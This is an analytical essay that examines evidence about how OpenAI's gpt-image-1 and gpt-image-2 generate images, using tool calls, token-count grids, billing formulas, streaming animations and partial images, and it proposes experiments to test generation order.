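OpenAI also lets chat models call the image model as a tool. A 2025 version of its developer guide, *Image generation*, lists gpt-image-1 as the only image model the tool supports and refers readers to a list of "mainline" models that can call the tool.

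One developer measured such a call and posted the results on OpenAI's forum as *Responses API Image Generation Token Usage*. The developer asked GPT-4o to create the OpenAI logo and just say "Done" afterwards. The usage report for GPT-4o showed 674 input tokens and 33 output tokens, none of them image tokens. OpenAI's usage page separately recorded 23 input tokens for gpt-image-1-2025-04-23. The developer took this to mean that the image model had received what GPT-4o wrote, minus the "Done".

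This is consistent with a chat model that writes a short prompt for another model. But the same developer believed that the tool also receives the chat's context, including past images. A single request with no earlier conversation could hardly test that. Usage records also show only how OpenAI accounts for the work, and OpenAI could log one network under two names.

The later documentation is harder to reconcile with a single network. In the sample code in OpenAI's September 2026 guide, *Image generation*, the chat model GPT-6 Astra calls gpt-image-2.5-sunburst. The chat model automatically rewrites the user's prompt, and developers can read the new wording in the `revised_prompt` field. OpenAI bills the chat model's tokens in addition to the image. Another copy of the guide has the same example with a different chat model, GPT-6.2 Astra, but the same image model.

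OpenAI's tool page from mid-2026 lists gpt-image-1, its "mini" version and two of the successors as models the tool can use. A developer could therefore have a 2026 chat model call gpt-image-1, which dates from April 2025, and in that case the chat model would not draw the picture itself. OpenAI has said that gpt-image-1 powers image generation in ChatGPT, so the original generator works without GPT-4o as the chat model.

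gpt-image-1 and GPT-4o could still have had identical weights in the spring of 2025, but I think it more likely that OpenAI derived the image model from GPT-4o and trained it further. This would explain the word "native", the phrase "language model" and the tool calls. The case for a separate model is stronger for the successors. In the system card for Images 2.0, OpenAI reasons that "image models are unable to create and execute code" in ways that would allow large-scale cyberattacks. OpenAI probably wouldn't write this about one of its chat models.

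### Tests of what the generator understands

If the same network generates both text and images, we might expect it to follow the same instructions for both. Li, Zhang and Cui (2025), in *Have we unified image generation and understanding yet?*, tested this with three kinds of prompt soon after the launch.

The first kind of test set a rule for the rest of the chat. The researchers told GPT-4o to treat "left" as "right" and vice versa, then asked for a dog on the left. It drew the dog on the left instead of the right. In another chat, they told it to add 3 to any number they mentioned. It followed the rule in text, replying that it would use 5 because the user had said 2. But when they asked for two dolphins, it drew two. It also failed to apply a similar rule about subtracting from numbers, and drew the five birds requested.

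When the researchers asked GPT-4o to remove the people sitting on a couch, it also altered the people standing behind the couch. When they asked it to turn a horse's reflection in water into a lion's, it changed the horse too. GPT-4o probably had trouble with changing one part of an existing picture rather than with drawing a mismatched reflection, since OpenAI's launch examples include a prompt for a cat whose reflection in a puddle is a tiger.

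The remaining tests required reasoning about a picture that GPT-4o had already made. After it drew a dog and a cat, the researchers told it to replace the dog with a cat and move the scene to a beach, but only if the original contained no cats. GPT-4o made both changes even though the original contained a cat.

Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has not achieved "true unification" of generation and understanding. They give a handful of examples and no success rates, so it is unclear how often these failures occur. Even if they were frequent, they would say little about the weights. What matters is how much more likely a failure $F$ is with separate networks than with a shared one:

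$$\frac{P(\text{separate}\mid F)}{P(\text{shared}\mid F)}=\frac{P(F\mid\text{separate})}{P(F\mid\text{shared})}\times\frac{P(\text{separate})}{P(\text{shared})}$$

If both designs fail about equally often, the first fraction on the right is close to 1, and the failure should hardly change anyone's opinion.

Open models, whose designs are public, give an idea of that fraction. In *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?*, Niu, Jin and colleagues (2025) asked several of them for pictures that required a small calculation, such as a picture of "3 - 2" erasers. Other prompts set up arbitrary rules (A means 1, and 1 means a cat) and asked for the animal that A represents. These prompts came in pairs, and a model had to get both right, to prevent it from scoring by guessing. A language model captioned each picture and compared the caption with the correct answer.

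Janus-Pro, an autoregressive model that handles both text and images, averaged 1.7 per cent. BAGEL, which the researchers classify as deeply integrating understanding and generation in one transformer, averaged 2.8 per cent. The more loosely joined systems did no worse. BLIP3-o got 1.7 per cent, and Qwen-Image, which passes a language model's internal state to a diffusion model, got 5 per cent. Other systems might behave differently, but tight integration does not guarantee success on tasks like the dolphin test.

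BAGEL's average rose to 50.8 per cent when it reasoned in text before drawing. The researchers also trained BAGEL on pictures that it had made this way and then classified as correct. After this training, its score on the easiest calculations without written reasoning rose from 7 to 29 per cent. The architecture had not changed, so the original failures were at least partly due to training.

Niu and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested facts. They fine-tuned the language part of each model on profiles of invented people, then asked for pictures that depended on those profiles. The mainstream designs failed at this too, although written reasoning helped. Larger comparisons are consistent with this. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (2026), for example, reports a clear gap between what unified models can answer in text and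 what they can draw.

Success would also be weak evidence that the chat model draws the image itself. A chat model could apply the rule and send a separate image model a request for five dolphins, and the image model would then draw five even if it had no information about the rule. In such a system, the picture of two dolphins might result from the chat model copying the "2" into its request. Reading the `revised_prompt` field in the API would help to locate the error.

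A better experiment would put a detail in the conversation, confirm that the rewritten prompt omits it, and look for it in the picture. If the detail appeared more often than expected by chance, the image model must have received something besides the prompt. This still wouldn't show that the chat model draws the image itself, since software can send an entire conversation to a separate network.

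### Asking GPT-4o about itself

On launch day, in the Hacker News discussion *4o Image Generation*, blixt (2025) described the new method as "effectively reasoning in pixel space". Another commenter disagreed, arguing that GPT-4o called a multimodal model that OpenAI had trained alongside it. Some users asked GPT-4o itself, and this commenter quoted its answer that "image generation is handled by a linked latent diffusion model".

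The commenter may be right about the separate model, but the quotation is poor evidence for it. OpenAI had stated that same day that the generator was autoregressive and contrasted it with diffusion. But GPT-4o's answer is a good description of DALL·E 3, which ChatGPT had used for well over a year. GPT-4o could easily have based its answer on text about the old system, regardless of how the new one worked.

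A network has no general way to inspect its own design while it generates text. It computes each token from the preceding text and its trained weights, which do not necessarily include an accurate description of the network. One commenter pointed out that OpenAI could train a model on such a description, but the model's answers about its design would be only as reliable as that description.

Research on language models gives further reason to doubt a model's account of its own architecture. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) lists a model's inaccurate descriptions of its own design and version as a recognised type of "identity confusion". In *STEMMA* (2026), models under adversarial prompting claimed that another company had made them, most often Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which concerns models' predictions of their own behaviour, such as how often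 they would answer yes to a question, finds that what models say about themselves is generic. It argues that nothing in ordinary training selects for accurate self-knowledge. Describing their own architecture should be harder still for models, because their past answers may at least appear in their training data.

GPT-4o is a better source on its tools, because software puts descriptions of them in its prompt. It can read the image tool's description and report that the tool exists and how to call it. In the forum developer's test, adding the image tool to a request containing a simple greeting raised the input from 10 tokens to 265, so the description took up about 255 tokens.

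The description doesn't have to include anything about the network behind the tool, though. In GPT-4o's answer, "linked" could have come from the prompt, while "latent diffusion" was probably a guess or something the model had learned about DALL·E 3. Users can also check for a tool call without relying on the model, which takes a few clicks in a browser's developer tools, according to a commenter in the same discussion. But the browser doesn't show which model handled the call.

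## What the published token counts imply

OpenAI's pricing documentation describes image tokens in more detail than anything the company published at launch. In a developer guide, OpenAI explains that its image models before gpt-image-2 "generate images by first producing specialized image tokens", and that the time and cost of generating an image are proportional to the number of tokens. The word "first" implies a later step that turns the tokens into pixels, but OpenAI doesn't describe that step.

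OpenAI doesn't say here that the model produces the tokens one after another, but a running time proportional to the number of tokens would fit that. *FlashAR* (2026) notes that the running time of a raster-order model grows this way. Its own method fills the grid diagonal by diagonal and needs 127 steps for a 64 by 64 grid instead of 4,096, so doubling the side of the grid only about doubles the number of steps. A Transfusion-style model is harder to rule out, because it processes every patch in every denoising pass and so also slows down with more patches. "Proportional" may also be loose wording, as this is a guide to costs.

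### The grid behind the counts

OpenAI lists the number of tokens for three quality settings and three sizes. The table splits each count into a grid, written as rows by columns, and a remainder.

| Quality | Square (1024×1024) | Portrait (1024×1536) | Landscape (1536×1024) | Pixels per grid position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 272 = 16×16 + 16 | 408 = 24×16 + 24 | 400 = 16×24 + 16 | 64×64 |
| Medium | 1,056 = 32×32 + 32 | 1,584 = 48×32 + 48 | 1,568 = 32×48 + 32 | 32×32 |
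| High | 4,160 = 64×64 + 64 | 6,240 = 96×64 + 96 | 6,208 = 64×96 + 64 | 16×16 |

With $R$ rows and $C$ columns, every count is:

$$N=RC+R=R(C+1)$$

The choice of 64, 32 and 16 pixels per position fixes all nine counts. This is stronger evidence than matching a single count such as 272, which can be split in many ways. The comparison between portrait and landscape is the most informative. The two shapes have the same area and the same number of grid positions, but a portrait image takes 8, 16 or 32 more tokens, exactly the number of extra rows it has. A fixed overhead per image, or a percentage added to the total, would not produce that difference.

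ChatGPT produces images in the same three sizes. *Preliminary Explorations with GPT-4o(mni) Native Image Generation* (2025) found that GPT-4o could produce no others and returned a 1024 by 1024 image even when the prompt asked for 256 by 256.

The extra token in each row could be an end-of-row marker. A transformer receives its tokens as a single sequence, and a marker shows where each row ends, which helps when images vary in shape. Some open models use such markers. Emu3-Gen generates image tokens in raster order with row separators, according to *Spatial Token Interleaving and Two-Pass BP Decoding for Semantic Image Transmission* (2026). In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) put similar markers between the rows of their language model's input images, with one code for every 16 by 16 pixels. The counts don't show how OpenAI would arrange its markers, because sixteen extra tokens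 could be one at the end of each row, or fifteen between the rows and one to close the image.

Row markers make most sense in a sequence laid out row by row, so the counts are some evidence for raster order. The evidence is indirect because a model could lay out its positions in rows but fill them in another order. But a model that fills the grid out of order, as MAR does, must be given each position's location, so it would have little use for row markers.

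### Counts that other designs would produce

A next-scale model has to process its smaller token maps as well as the full-sized one, as *Next-Dense-Stride Prediction for Multimodal Autoregressive Visual Modeling* (2026) points out. For a 256 by 256 picture, VAR uses ten maps, the last of them 16 by 16:

$$1^2+2^2+3^2+4^2+5^2+6^2+8^2+10^2+13^2+16^2=680$$

Tian and colleagues compared VAR with a raster-order model that generates a picture of the same size in 256 steps, one for each position in a 16 by 16 grid. A 16 by 16 map would account for 256 of gpt-image-1's 272 tokens, leaving only 16 for anything else.

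OpenAI could have used fewer maps. A model with one coarse map and one fine map would fit both 272, which is $16^2+4^2$, and 4,160, which is $64^2+8^2$. It wouldn't fit the medium-quality count, where 32 tokens remain after the 32 by 32 map, because 32 is neither a square nor a sum of different squares. The difference between the portrait and landscape counts is a bigger problem, because turning a picture on its side also turns each of its maps and leaves the total unchanged. Unless OpenAI bills for something other than the maps, this is good evidence against next-scale prediction, which Yan and colleagues had considered as a possible design for GPT-4o.

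Some newer tokenizers have no grid. *VibeToken* (2026) describes one that represents a picture of any resolution as a sequence of 64 to 256 tokens. Such a tokenizer would have no rows to mark, and there would be no obvious reason for a portrait picture to need more tokens than a landscape one.

The counts do not show whether the tokens are discrete or continuous, since either kind could fill the same grid. MAR, which uses continuous tokens, would fit if it ran in raster order with row markers. The counts also do not identify the decoder. *Emu3.5* (2025) describes a model that can send the same number of discrete tokens to either an ordinary decoder or a diffusion decoder.

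### How much detail the tokens can hold

The counts do allow a rough estimate of how much work the decoder has to do. An uncompressed 1024 by 1024 picture takes about 25.2 million bits. Suppose that gpt-image-1's tokens are discrete and come from a list of 16,384 codes, a plausible number but one that OpenAI has not disclosed. Each token then carries at most 14 bits, and a high-quality square picture has:

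$$4{,}160\times 14=58{,}240\text{ bits}$$

This is about one part in 432 of the original. The first DALL·E, whose tokenizer already lost fur and lettering, is a useful comparison.

| Picture | Bits in the tokens | Bits per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 1, 256×256 | 13,312 | 0.20 |
| gpt-image-1, high, 1024×1024 | 58,240 | 0.056 |
| gpt-image-1, medium, 1024×1024 | 14,784 | 0.014 |
| gpt-image-1, low, 1024×1024 | 3,808 | 0.0036 |

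The assumed length of the list of codes has little effect on the total, because doubling it adds only one bit per token. With Emu3.5's 131,072 codes, the total for a high-quality image rises to about 71,000 bits. Matching DALL·E 1's bits per pixel would take about 51 bits per token.

The comparison with raw pixels exaggerates the loss, since neighbouring pixels are usually similar and ordinary compression uses that similarity to shrink the file. But even a JPEG photograph of this size often takes 100 kilobytes or more, while the tokens take about 7 kilobytes at high quality and less than half a kilobyte at low quality.

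The decoder therefore has to supply much of the fine detail. This is fairly routine at high quality, where each token covers 16 by 16 pixels. VAR and Emu3.5 have the same ratio in their full-sized grids, and both rebuild pictures with single-pass decoders. At low quality, each grid position covers 64 by 64 pixels. The transformer might then be generating ordinary 16-pixel tokens for a picture of only 256 by 256 pixels, which a later component enlarges. Emu3.5's diffusion decoder does something similar on a smaller scale. It produces pictures at twice the resolution of the ordinary decoder from the same tokens, so each token covers 32 by 32 pixels, as at gpt-image-1's medium setting.

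This makes a generative decoder more likely, one that invents plausible detail instead of only reconstructing what the tokens specify. A diffusion decoder is one example, but a single-pass decoder with adversarial training can also invent texture. The estimate also depends on the tokens being discrete. If each grid position contained sixteen 16-bit real numbers, a high-quality picture would have more than a million bits, and the decoder would have far less to invent.

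### Whether OpenAI bills for real tokens

The argument so far has assumed that the model generates as many tokens as OpenAI bills for. OpenAI's charges for uploaded pictures show why this might be wrong. OpenAI says it bills a picture uploaded to GPT-4o as 85 tokens plus 170 for each 512-pixel tile, and one uploaded to the smaller GPT-4o mini as 2,833 plus 5,667 for each tile, about 33.3 times as many. When GPT-4o mini launched in July 2024, its input tokens were 33.3 times cheaper than GPT-4o's (15 cents per million against 5 dollars), so a picture cost the same on either model. OpenAI evidently set the mini's token counts to match GPT-4o's price per picture.

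For many later models, OpenAI counts patches of 32 by 32 pixels and multiplies the result by a factor between 1.2 and 2.46. Researchers can still learn about the patches from the billed token counts. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026) describes sending blank white pictures of various sizes to several companies' models and recording the tokens billed. *Know When to Zoom* (2026) used the companies' rules to predict the counts, and the predictions matched the reported counts for every test picture of one kind that the services accepted. But these researchers had the multiplier from OpenAI's documentation. Without it, a count of 1,229 tokens would be hard to recognize as a grid of 32 by 32 patches, or 1,024, multiplied by 1.2.

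A single token count can also suggest a grid that may not exist. *A Picture is Worth 170 Tokens* (Willison, 2024) describes Oran Looney's investigation of the 170 tokens that OpenAI charges for each GPT-4o tile. The number 170 is 13×13 + 1, which could be a 13 by 13 grid plus one token that summarises the tile. Looney tested GPT-4o by asking it to list coloured icons arranged in grids. It listed a 5 by 5 grid perfectly, got 38 of 49 icons right in a 7 by 7 grid, and failed completely at 13 by 13. A network might have a token for every icon and still fail to list them, so the test doesn't refute the 13 by 13 reading. But OpenAI charges 150 or 140 tokens for the same tile on other models, and neither number is one more than a square.

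gpt-image-1's prices do not always match its counts either. At launch, OpenAI quoted rough prices of $0.02, $0.07 and $0.19 for square pictures, but at $40 per million tokens the counts give $0.011, $0.042 and $0.166. OpenAI's later price list agrees with the counts to within a tenth of a cent. For a low-quality square picture from gpt-image-1-mini, OpenAI lists $0.005, more than twice the cost of 272 tokens at the $8 rate on OpenAI's *GPT Image 1 mini* page. These listed prices may include something besides the output tokens.

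Usage records also show token counts, and they are worth checking because they can differ from the documentation. A developer posting in *Vision Pricing calculator*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, got a usage report of 272 output tokens from gpt-image-1. In *Image token counts in GPT-4.1 don't match docs*, another developer found 772 input tokens where the documentation gave 1,024. However, usage records show what OpenAI billed, which can include charges that don't correspond to image tokens, such as a flat fee for each preview picture.

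The best reason to take gpt-image-1's token counts literally is that they include differences too small to affect the listed price. OpenAI charges 8 more tokens for a portrait image than for a landscape one, then rounds both to the same price. Someone inventing a price table would have little reason to include that difference, so it looks like a by-product of how the model represents images.

When developers edit a square picture with gpt-image-1 and ask for high fidelity to the original, OpenAI adds 4,160 input tokens, the same number as for a high-quality square output. This would make sense if the software turned the original into the same grid of tokens that the model generates. For other shapes, OpenAI adds 6,240 tokens, the portrait count, even when the picture is closer to landscape. An exact landscape count would be 6,208, so OpenAI seems to have simplified at least this charge.

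### The formula for gpt-image-2

With gpt-image-2, OpenAI replaced the table of nine counts with an online calculator, whose counts no longer fit $R(C+1)$. On launch day, a forum user pointed out in a post reproduced in *Livestream starting now* (2026) that a 1024 by 1024 picture divides into 4,096 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, but the calculator gave 7,024 tokens at high quality. The user suggested looking for the formula in the JavaScript on OpenAI's website.

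A forum member later published code for the formula in *Gpt-image-2 output pricing calculator*. Each quality setting has a number $q$, which is 16 for low, 48 for medium and 96 for high. The longer side of the picture gets $q$ grid positions. The shorter side gets $s$, which is $q$ reduced in proportion to the picture's shape and rounded to a whole number. For a picture $w$ pixels wide and $h$ pixels high, the bill is:

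$$N=\left\lceil q\,s\times\frac{2{,}000{,}000+wh}{4{,}000{,}000}\right\rceil$$

The outer brackets mean rounding up. For a high-quality square image, this gives $96\times 96\times 0.762$, or 7,024 tokens, which costs $0.211 at $30 per million. The other prices OpenAI lists for these sizes also match.

| Quality | Size | Grid ($q\times s$) | Multiplier | Tokens | Calculated cost | OpenAI's price |
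|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1024×1024 | 16×16 | 0.762 | 196 | $0.0059 | $0.006 |
| Medium | 1024×1024 | 48×48 | 0.762 | 1,756 | $0.0527 | $0.053 |
| High | 1024×1024 | 96×96 | 0.762 | 7,024 | $0.2107 | $0.211 |
| Low | 1536×1024 | 16×11 | 0.893 | 158 | $0.0047 | $0.005 |
| Medium | 1536×1024 | 48×32 | 0.893 | 1,372 | $0.0412 | $0.041 |
| High | 1536×1024 | 96×64 | 0.893 | 5,488 | $0.1646 | $0.165 |

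These matches show that the code reproduces OpenAI's price list, but not that OpenAI bills this way in practice. At least one reported charge also matches the formula. In *OpenAI must document the input image pricing of gpt-image-2 (so I did)*, a developer reports being charged 54 output tokens for a low-quality image of 1440 by 480 pixels. The formula gives a grid of 16 by 5 and a multiplier of 0.673. Their product is 53.8 tokens, which rounds up to 54.

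A larger landscape picture takes fewer tokens than a square one, which is compatible with a literal grid because 96 by 64 has fewer positions than 96 by 96. The formula's multiplier is harder to reconcile with a literal grid. At low quality, OpenAI charges 196 tokens for a square picture whose supposed grid has 256 positions. At high quality, a picture of 1792 by 1024 pixels takes 5,063 tokens and one of 3584 by 2048 takes 12,329, although the formula's grid is 96 by 55 for both. If the model actually generated 7,024 tokens for a square picture, the closest they could come to filling a square grid would be 16 by 439. Portrait and landscape pictures also now have equal counts, so the earlier sign of row markers is gone.

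Perhaps the transformer generates a grid whose size depends only on quality and shape, and OpenAI uses the multiplier to charge for the extra work of decoding larger pictures. The multiplier is 0.5 plus 0.25 per million pixels, which would fit work with a fixed part and a part that grows with resolution, but would fit a purely commercial decision equally well. The 2.5 models have a "complexity" setting that can slow generation but has no separate fee, so the bill is no longer a reliable guide to how much computation the model does.

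The charges for pictures that users upload to gpt-image-2 are ambiguous in a different way. An early version of the forum post on them, *OpenAI must document the input image pricing of gpt-image-2* (2026), explains the charges by assuming that the software halves large pictures and cuts them into 16-pixel patches. The later version assumes instead that the software leaves large pictures at their original size, enlarges small ones, and uses 32-pixel patches. Either way, a 1024 by 1024 picture becomes a 32 by 32 grid and counts as 1,024 tokens. gpt-image-1's output counts have the same limitation. They suggest a 16 by 16 grid for a low-quality square picture, but we can't tell from them whether each token describes 64 by 64 pixels of the finished image or 16 by 16 pixels of a smaller one that the software enlarges afterwards.

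## In what order the image is produced

Users of 4o image generation could watch their pictures appear, which seems like the most direct evidence about order. On launch day, while OpenAI was still moving accounts over from DALL·E 3, people used the animation to tell the two generators apart. In the Hacker News discussion in which blixt took part, the commenter og_kalu wrote that the new pictures went "from mostly blurry to clear starting from the top". Another commenter, coder543, wrote that a picture came from GPT-4o if it appeared slowly from top to bottom, over at least 30 seconds.

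heise online described two phases. A coarse version of the whole picture forms quickly out of noise, and then the final picture builds up line by line from the top. By this account, every pixel drawn in the second phase is already final. *Adventures in pixel space* adds that pictures sometimes got stuck partway, because of rate limits or a content violation. The part that had not yet rendered looked like a very early stage of diffusion.

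The lower part of the image was therefore blurred rather than blank while the user waited. An explanation of the animation has to account for both the blur and the top-to-bottom movement.

### Explanations for the animation

On Hacker News, minimaxir suggested that GPT-4o generates image tokens and decodes them much as the first DALL·E did, so ChatGPT can show the top of a picture before the rest exists. A square picture takes 1,056 tokens at medium quality and 4,160 at high quality. The speed is plausible because generating one in 30 seconds would require about 35 or 139 tokens a second, which is within the normal range for a large language model. But in raster order, the model has produced nothing for the lower rows when it finishes the upper ones, so the blur in the lower part of the picture must come from somewhere else.

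Another commenter, fpgaminer, proposed two passes. The transformer produces all the image tokens, and a small, quick decoder turns them into a very low-resolution picture. A stronger decoder then uses diffusion to draw the full-resolution picture one patch at a time, conditioning each patch on the tokens, the small picture and the patches already drawn. This explains both the blur and the movement. Under this proposal, the order on screen is the order in which the second decoder draws the patches, and the transformer could have produced its tokens in any order. The blurred picture could appear only after the transformer had finished, so the transformer would have to be fast and the second decoder slow.

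In a different two-pass design, the transformer itself would first generate a small picture and then a large one. The small picture would need its own tokens, but OpenAI's published token counts allow only one extra token per row.

In reply to fpgaminer, og_kalu pointed to next-scale prediction as a more recent form of autoregression. Yan and colleagues considered it because they saw the picture become sharper and more detailed in ChatGPT. But next-scale prediction does not explain why users did not see the top and bottom sharpen together, as they should if the model, like VAR, samples all the tokens of a map at once. An ordinary diffusion model also sharpens the entire picture gradually, so the sharpening does not favour next-scale prediction over diffusion. Yan and colleagues later rejected next-scale prediction because of a classifier's results.

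The best guess in Lambert's (2025) Interconnects article, *GPT-4o's images and lessons from native input-output multimodality*, was a rough autoregressive pass followed by diffusion. If the display followed that process, users would see rough tiles fill the frame from the top and then the whole picture sharpen at once, but they saw nearly the reverse.

| How the model works | What a faithful display would show |
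|---|---|
| Raster order, single-pass decoder | Finished rows at the top and nothing below |
| Small picture first, then patches from the top | A blurred whole, then sharp rows from the top |
| Next-scale prediction | A blurred whole that sharpens everywhere, in steps |
| Whole-image diffusion | Noise that clears everywhere |
| Rough autoregressive pass, then diffusion | Rough tiles from the top, then sharpening everywhere |

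Only the second row matches the animation, but the comparison assumes that the animation shows how the image is really produced. Taek, the commenter who had asked GPT-4o about its own design, wrote that "the animation is a lie". One of Taek's reasons was that the animation replays when the user refreshes the page. If so, ChatGPT can show the animation for a finished picture, although the page could also be replaying stored stages of the real process. Taek also thought that a separate tool visibly enlarged the picture after it first appeared, which conflicts with heise online's description of pixels that are final as soon as they appear.

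fpgaminer also allowed for a display effect, calling it a possible "gimmick to slow down requests", and had been misled by OpenAI's displays before. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models, their answers arrived all at once, and fpgaminer concluded that the models drafted and refined an entire answer as they reasoned. OpenAI later turned on streaming, and the text arrived piece by piece like any other model's.

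In *Gpt-image-1 image progression/status like in the app*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes the iPhone app as showing a new picture periodically, with an "opacity layer progress effect". This is some evidence that the app shows a few real intermediate pictures and smooths the transitions between them. Someone replied that developers could create their own preview for edits by blurring the picture the user had uploaded, so a blurred picture on the screen may not come from the image model.

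The stuck pictures suggest that the animation is somehow connected to the computation, since an effect on a timer would normally continue to the bottom. But the app could also freeze the effect when it receives an error. The animation is modest evidence that something proceeds from top to bottom, and it doesn't show whether that is the transformer, the decoder or the app.

### Partial images in the API

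Developers can request up to three partial images, which arrive before the final one and without the app's effects. OpenAI's *Image Streaming* describes each as data "suitable for rendering as an image", so each is a picture file that opens on its own.

Developers have described the contents of partial images only loosely. A forum post, *Introducing support for remote MCP servers, image generation, Code Interpreter, and more*, describes the setting as the number of parts of the image "(from top to bottom)" to send back. In *How can I get the progress percentage of image generation*, another user says that a partial image is "the actual picture like in chatGPT". The first description favours a top-down order, but neither specifies what fills the unfinished part, which would be the most informative detail.

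An empty lower, unfinished part would fit a raster-order model with a plain decoder. A blurred but accurate lower part would mean that some version of the whole picture already existed. If the lower part looked plausible but differed from the final picture, a diffusion decoder could have received only the first rows of tokens and generated the rest.

Repeated runs of one prompt could separate the last two cases. Let $P_i$ be the lower half of the partial image in run $i$, and $F_i$ the lower half of that run's final picture, blurred to the same degree. With $d$ as any measure of the difference between two pictures, the comparison is:

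$$d(P_i,F_i)\quad\text{against}\quad\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j\neq i}d(P_i,F_j)$$

Here $m$ is the number of runs. If the partial image resembles its own final picture much more than the others, the model had already determined part of the lower half. If the two values are about equal, the blur is a guess from the prompt or a decoration. The test needs varied pictures, because a prompt that always gave green grass at the bottom would make every lower half look alike. It also needs lower halves that can't be predicted from the upper ones.

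If a diffusion decoder started from fresh noise for each partial image, the fine texture of the finished rows in the upper half would change between partial images, even if the tokens stayed the same. Identical pixels in those rows would fit heise online's account, though a decoder that reused the same noise might also produce them.

Partial images are easy to collect with an OpenAI example script, a copy of which is hosted by Debian. The script asks gpt-image-1 for a baby sea otter with three partial images, saves each as a PNG file and prints its length. The lengths alone would not show whether detail appears from the top or everywhere at once. PNG compresses blurred areas well, so the files should grow as detail appears in either case.

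### What a partial image costs

According to OpenAI's guide, each partial image adds 100 image output tokens to the bill. At gpt-image-1's rate of $40 per million, that is $0.004 each, or $0.012 for three. This matches the extra cost that a developer calculated in *Responses API*, a forum thread about streaming problems.

OpenAI charges 100 tokens for each preview, whatever the picture's size, which is weak evidence for a separate rendering pass. A decoder that worked row by row could send the finished rows early with little extra computation, whereas one that normally ran once, after all the tokens were ready, would need an additional run for each preview. But such a run should take more work for a larger picture, and the charge stays the same. It adds 37 per cent to the token count of a low-quality square picture and 1.6 per cent to that of a high-quality portrait one. The round number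 looks more like a fee, which could also cover safety checks on the previews or the cost of sending them.

OpenAI also warns that developers may receive fewer partial images than they requested if the full image finishes quickly. If the software sent previews after fixed shares of the rows, such as a quarter, a half and three quarters, developers would receive all three even when the image finished quickly. OpenAI more likely sends previews at timed intervals, or prepares them alongside the main process and drops any that would arrive too late. The second possibility again fits a separate rendering pass. However, the current guide covers the 2.5 models, and gpt-image-1 may have worked differently.

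### Cropping at the bottom

OpenAI acknowledged at launch that GPT-4o sometimes cropped long pictures, such as posters, too tightly, especially near the bottom. A raster-order model could easily make this mistake, because it fixes the size of the heading and the upper figures before it draws anything below them. If it makes them too large, it runs out of room. There is no obvious reason why a model that lays out the whole picture at once would crop the bottom more than the top.

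Cropped training pictures could have the same effect. People who trim a photograph or poster usually keep the face or title and cut off what is below it, and a model of any design can learn to imitate that. Yan and colleagues also found that GPT-4o cropped uploaded pictures or changed their proportions when they had asked for no changes, so it may have had trouble with framing in general.

Requesting upside-down posters would help distinguish these explanations. If the model crops because it runs out of room, it should still cut off the poster at the bottom of the canvas. If it learned to crop from trimmed posters, it should cut off the foot of the poster, which is now at the top. Without such a test, the admission is only slight evidence for raster order.

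### A test of generation order

A more direct test would use a picture whose top depends on something the model has to settle at the bottom. *Distilling Specialized Orders for Visual Generation* (Pramanik, Sghaier and colleagues, 2025) points out that order would make no difference to a model that had learned the distribution of images perfectly, so checking whether the two parts match is not enough. The test has to rely on the model's mistakes, which requires a task that is harder in one direction than in the other.

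Multiplication is such a task, because multiplying two numbers is easier than factoring their product. The prompt could be: "Two football shirts hang along the bottom edge. One has a number from 7 to 9 and the other a two-digit number that does not end in 0, both chosen at random. A scoreboard along the top edge shows the two numbers multiplied together." A second version would put the shirts at the top and the scoreboard at the bottom.

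With the shirts at the top, a raster-order model can multiply two numbers that it has already drawn. With the scoreboard at the top, it has to write the product before it has drawn either factor. If it hasn't chosen the factors in advance, most numbers that it might write leave it with no correct way to finish, because they are not multiples of 7, 8 or 9:

$$\frac{6}{7}\times\frac{7}{8}\times\frac{8}{9}=\frac{2}{3}$$

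Without planning, then, it should succeed at most about a third of the time in this version, and considerably more often in the other.

Next-scale prediction and whole-image diffusion both develop the top and bottom of the image together, so swapping top and bottom should make little difference under either method. The test could therefore distinguish raster order from these two methods, but not the two from each other.

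People usually write a product after its factors, which might make the version with the shirts at the top easier for any model. Two more versions would check for this by placing the shirts to the left or right of the scoreboard, at the same height. A model that draws in raster order would draw the top of every large number before the lower parts of any, so swapping left and right should matter little. If the habit of writing the product last is the cause, swapping left and right should matter as much as swapping top and bottom. If moving the shirts from top to bottom lowers accuracy much more than moving them from left to right, generation order is the better explanation.

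A hundred pictures of each version would be a reasonable number. If accuracy were 80 per cent in one version and 60 per cent in another, the standard error of the difference would be:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{100}+\frac{0.6\times0.4}{100}}\approx0.063$$

The 20-point gap is more than three times that, and an experiment of this size would detect it almost nine times in ten. Generating all 400 pictures with gpt-image-1 at medium quality would cost about $17.

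The most serious confound is that the chat model may do the arithmetic first and put all three numbers into its request, as it could have done with the dolphins. To avoid this, researchers could call gpt-image-1 directly, or use the chat model and discard every picture whose `revised_prompt` contains the numbers. For Images 2.0, they would also need to turn off thinking mode.

The image model could also plan internally, without outputting the plan. At high quality, a number 128 pixels tall spans eight rows of tokens, so a raster-order model has to draw the top slice of every digit before it can complete any of them. To draw large numbers correctly, it must have mostly determined the digits by then, and it might have determined the factors too. A large gap would therefore be good evidence for raster order, but the absence of a gap would be only weak evidence against it.

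The test may need easier numbers. Niu and colleagues found that open models usually failed at small calculations unless they reasoned in text first. If gpt-image-1 failed every version of the test, we could not use the results to infer the order in which it produces the image.

### Models that can use any order

Even clear evidence of raster order would show only how OpenAI ran the model, because engineers can use raster order every time even if the network has learned to generate image tokens in many orders.

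Pramanik, Pedersoli and Yin (2026), in *Unlocking Any-Order Generation in Pretrained Autoregressive Image Models*, showed how to add this ability to existing models, including LlamaGen. An ordinary raster-order model never has to be told which position comes next. In a random order, the same visible patches might precede a patch of sky or a patch of face, and the network cannot make a sensible prediction without knowing which. The researchers therefore add a learned vector for the next position to each input:

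$$\tilde{h}_t=h_t+E_{\sigma(t+1)}$$

$h_t$ is the token at step $t$, $\sigma$ is the chosen order, and $E_{\sigma(t+1)}$ is the vector for the next position in that order. Training starts in raster order and gradually mixes in random orders, because a sudden change would destroy much of what the network had learned.

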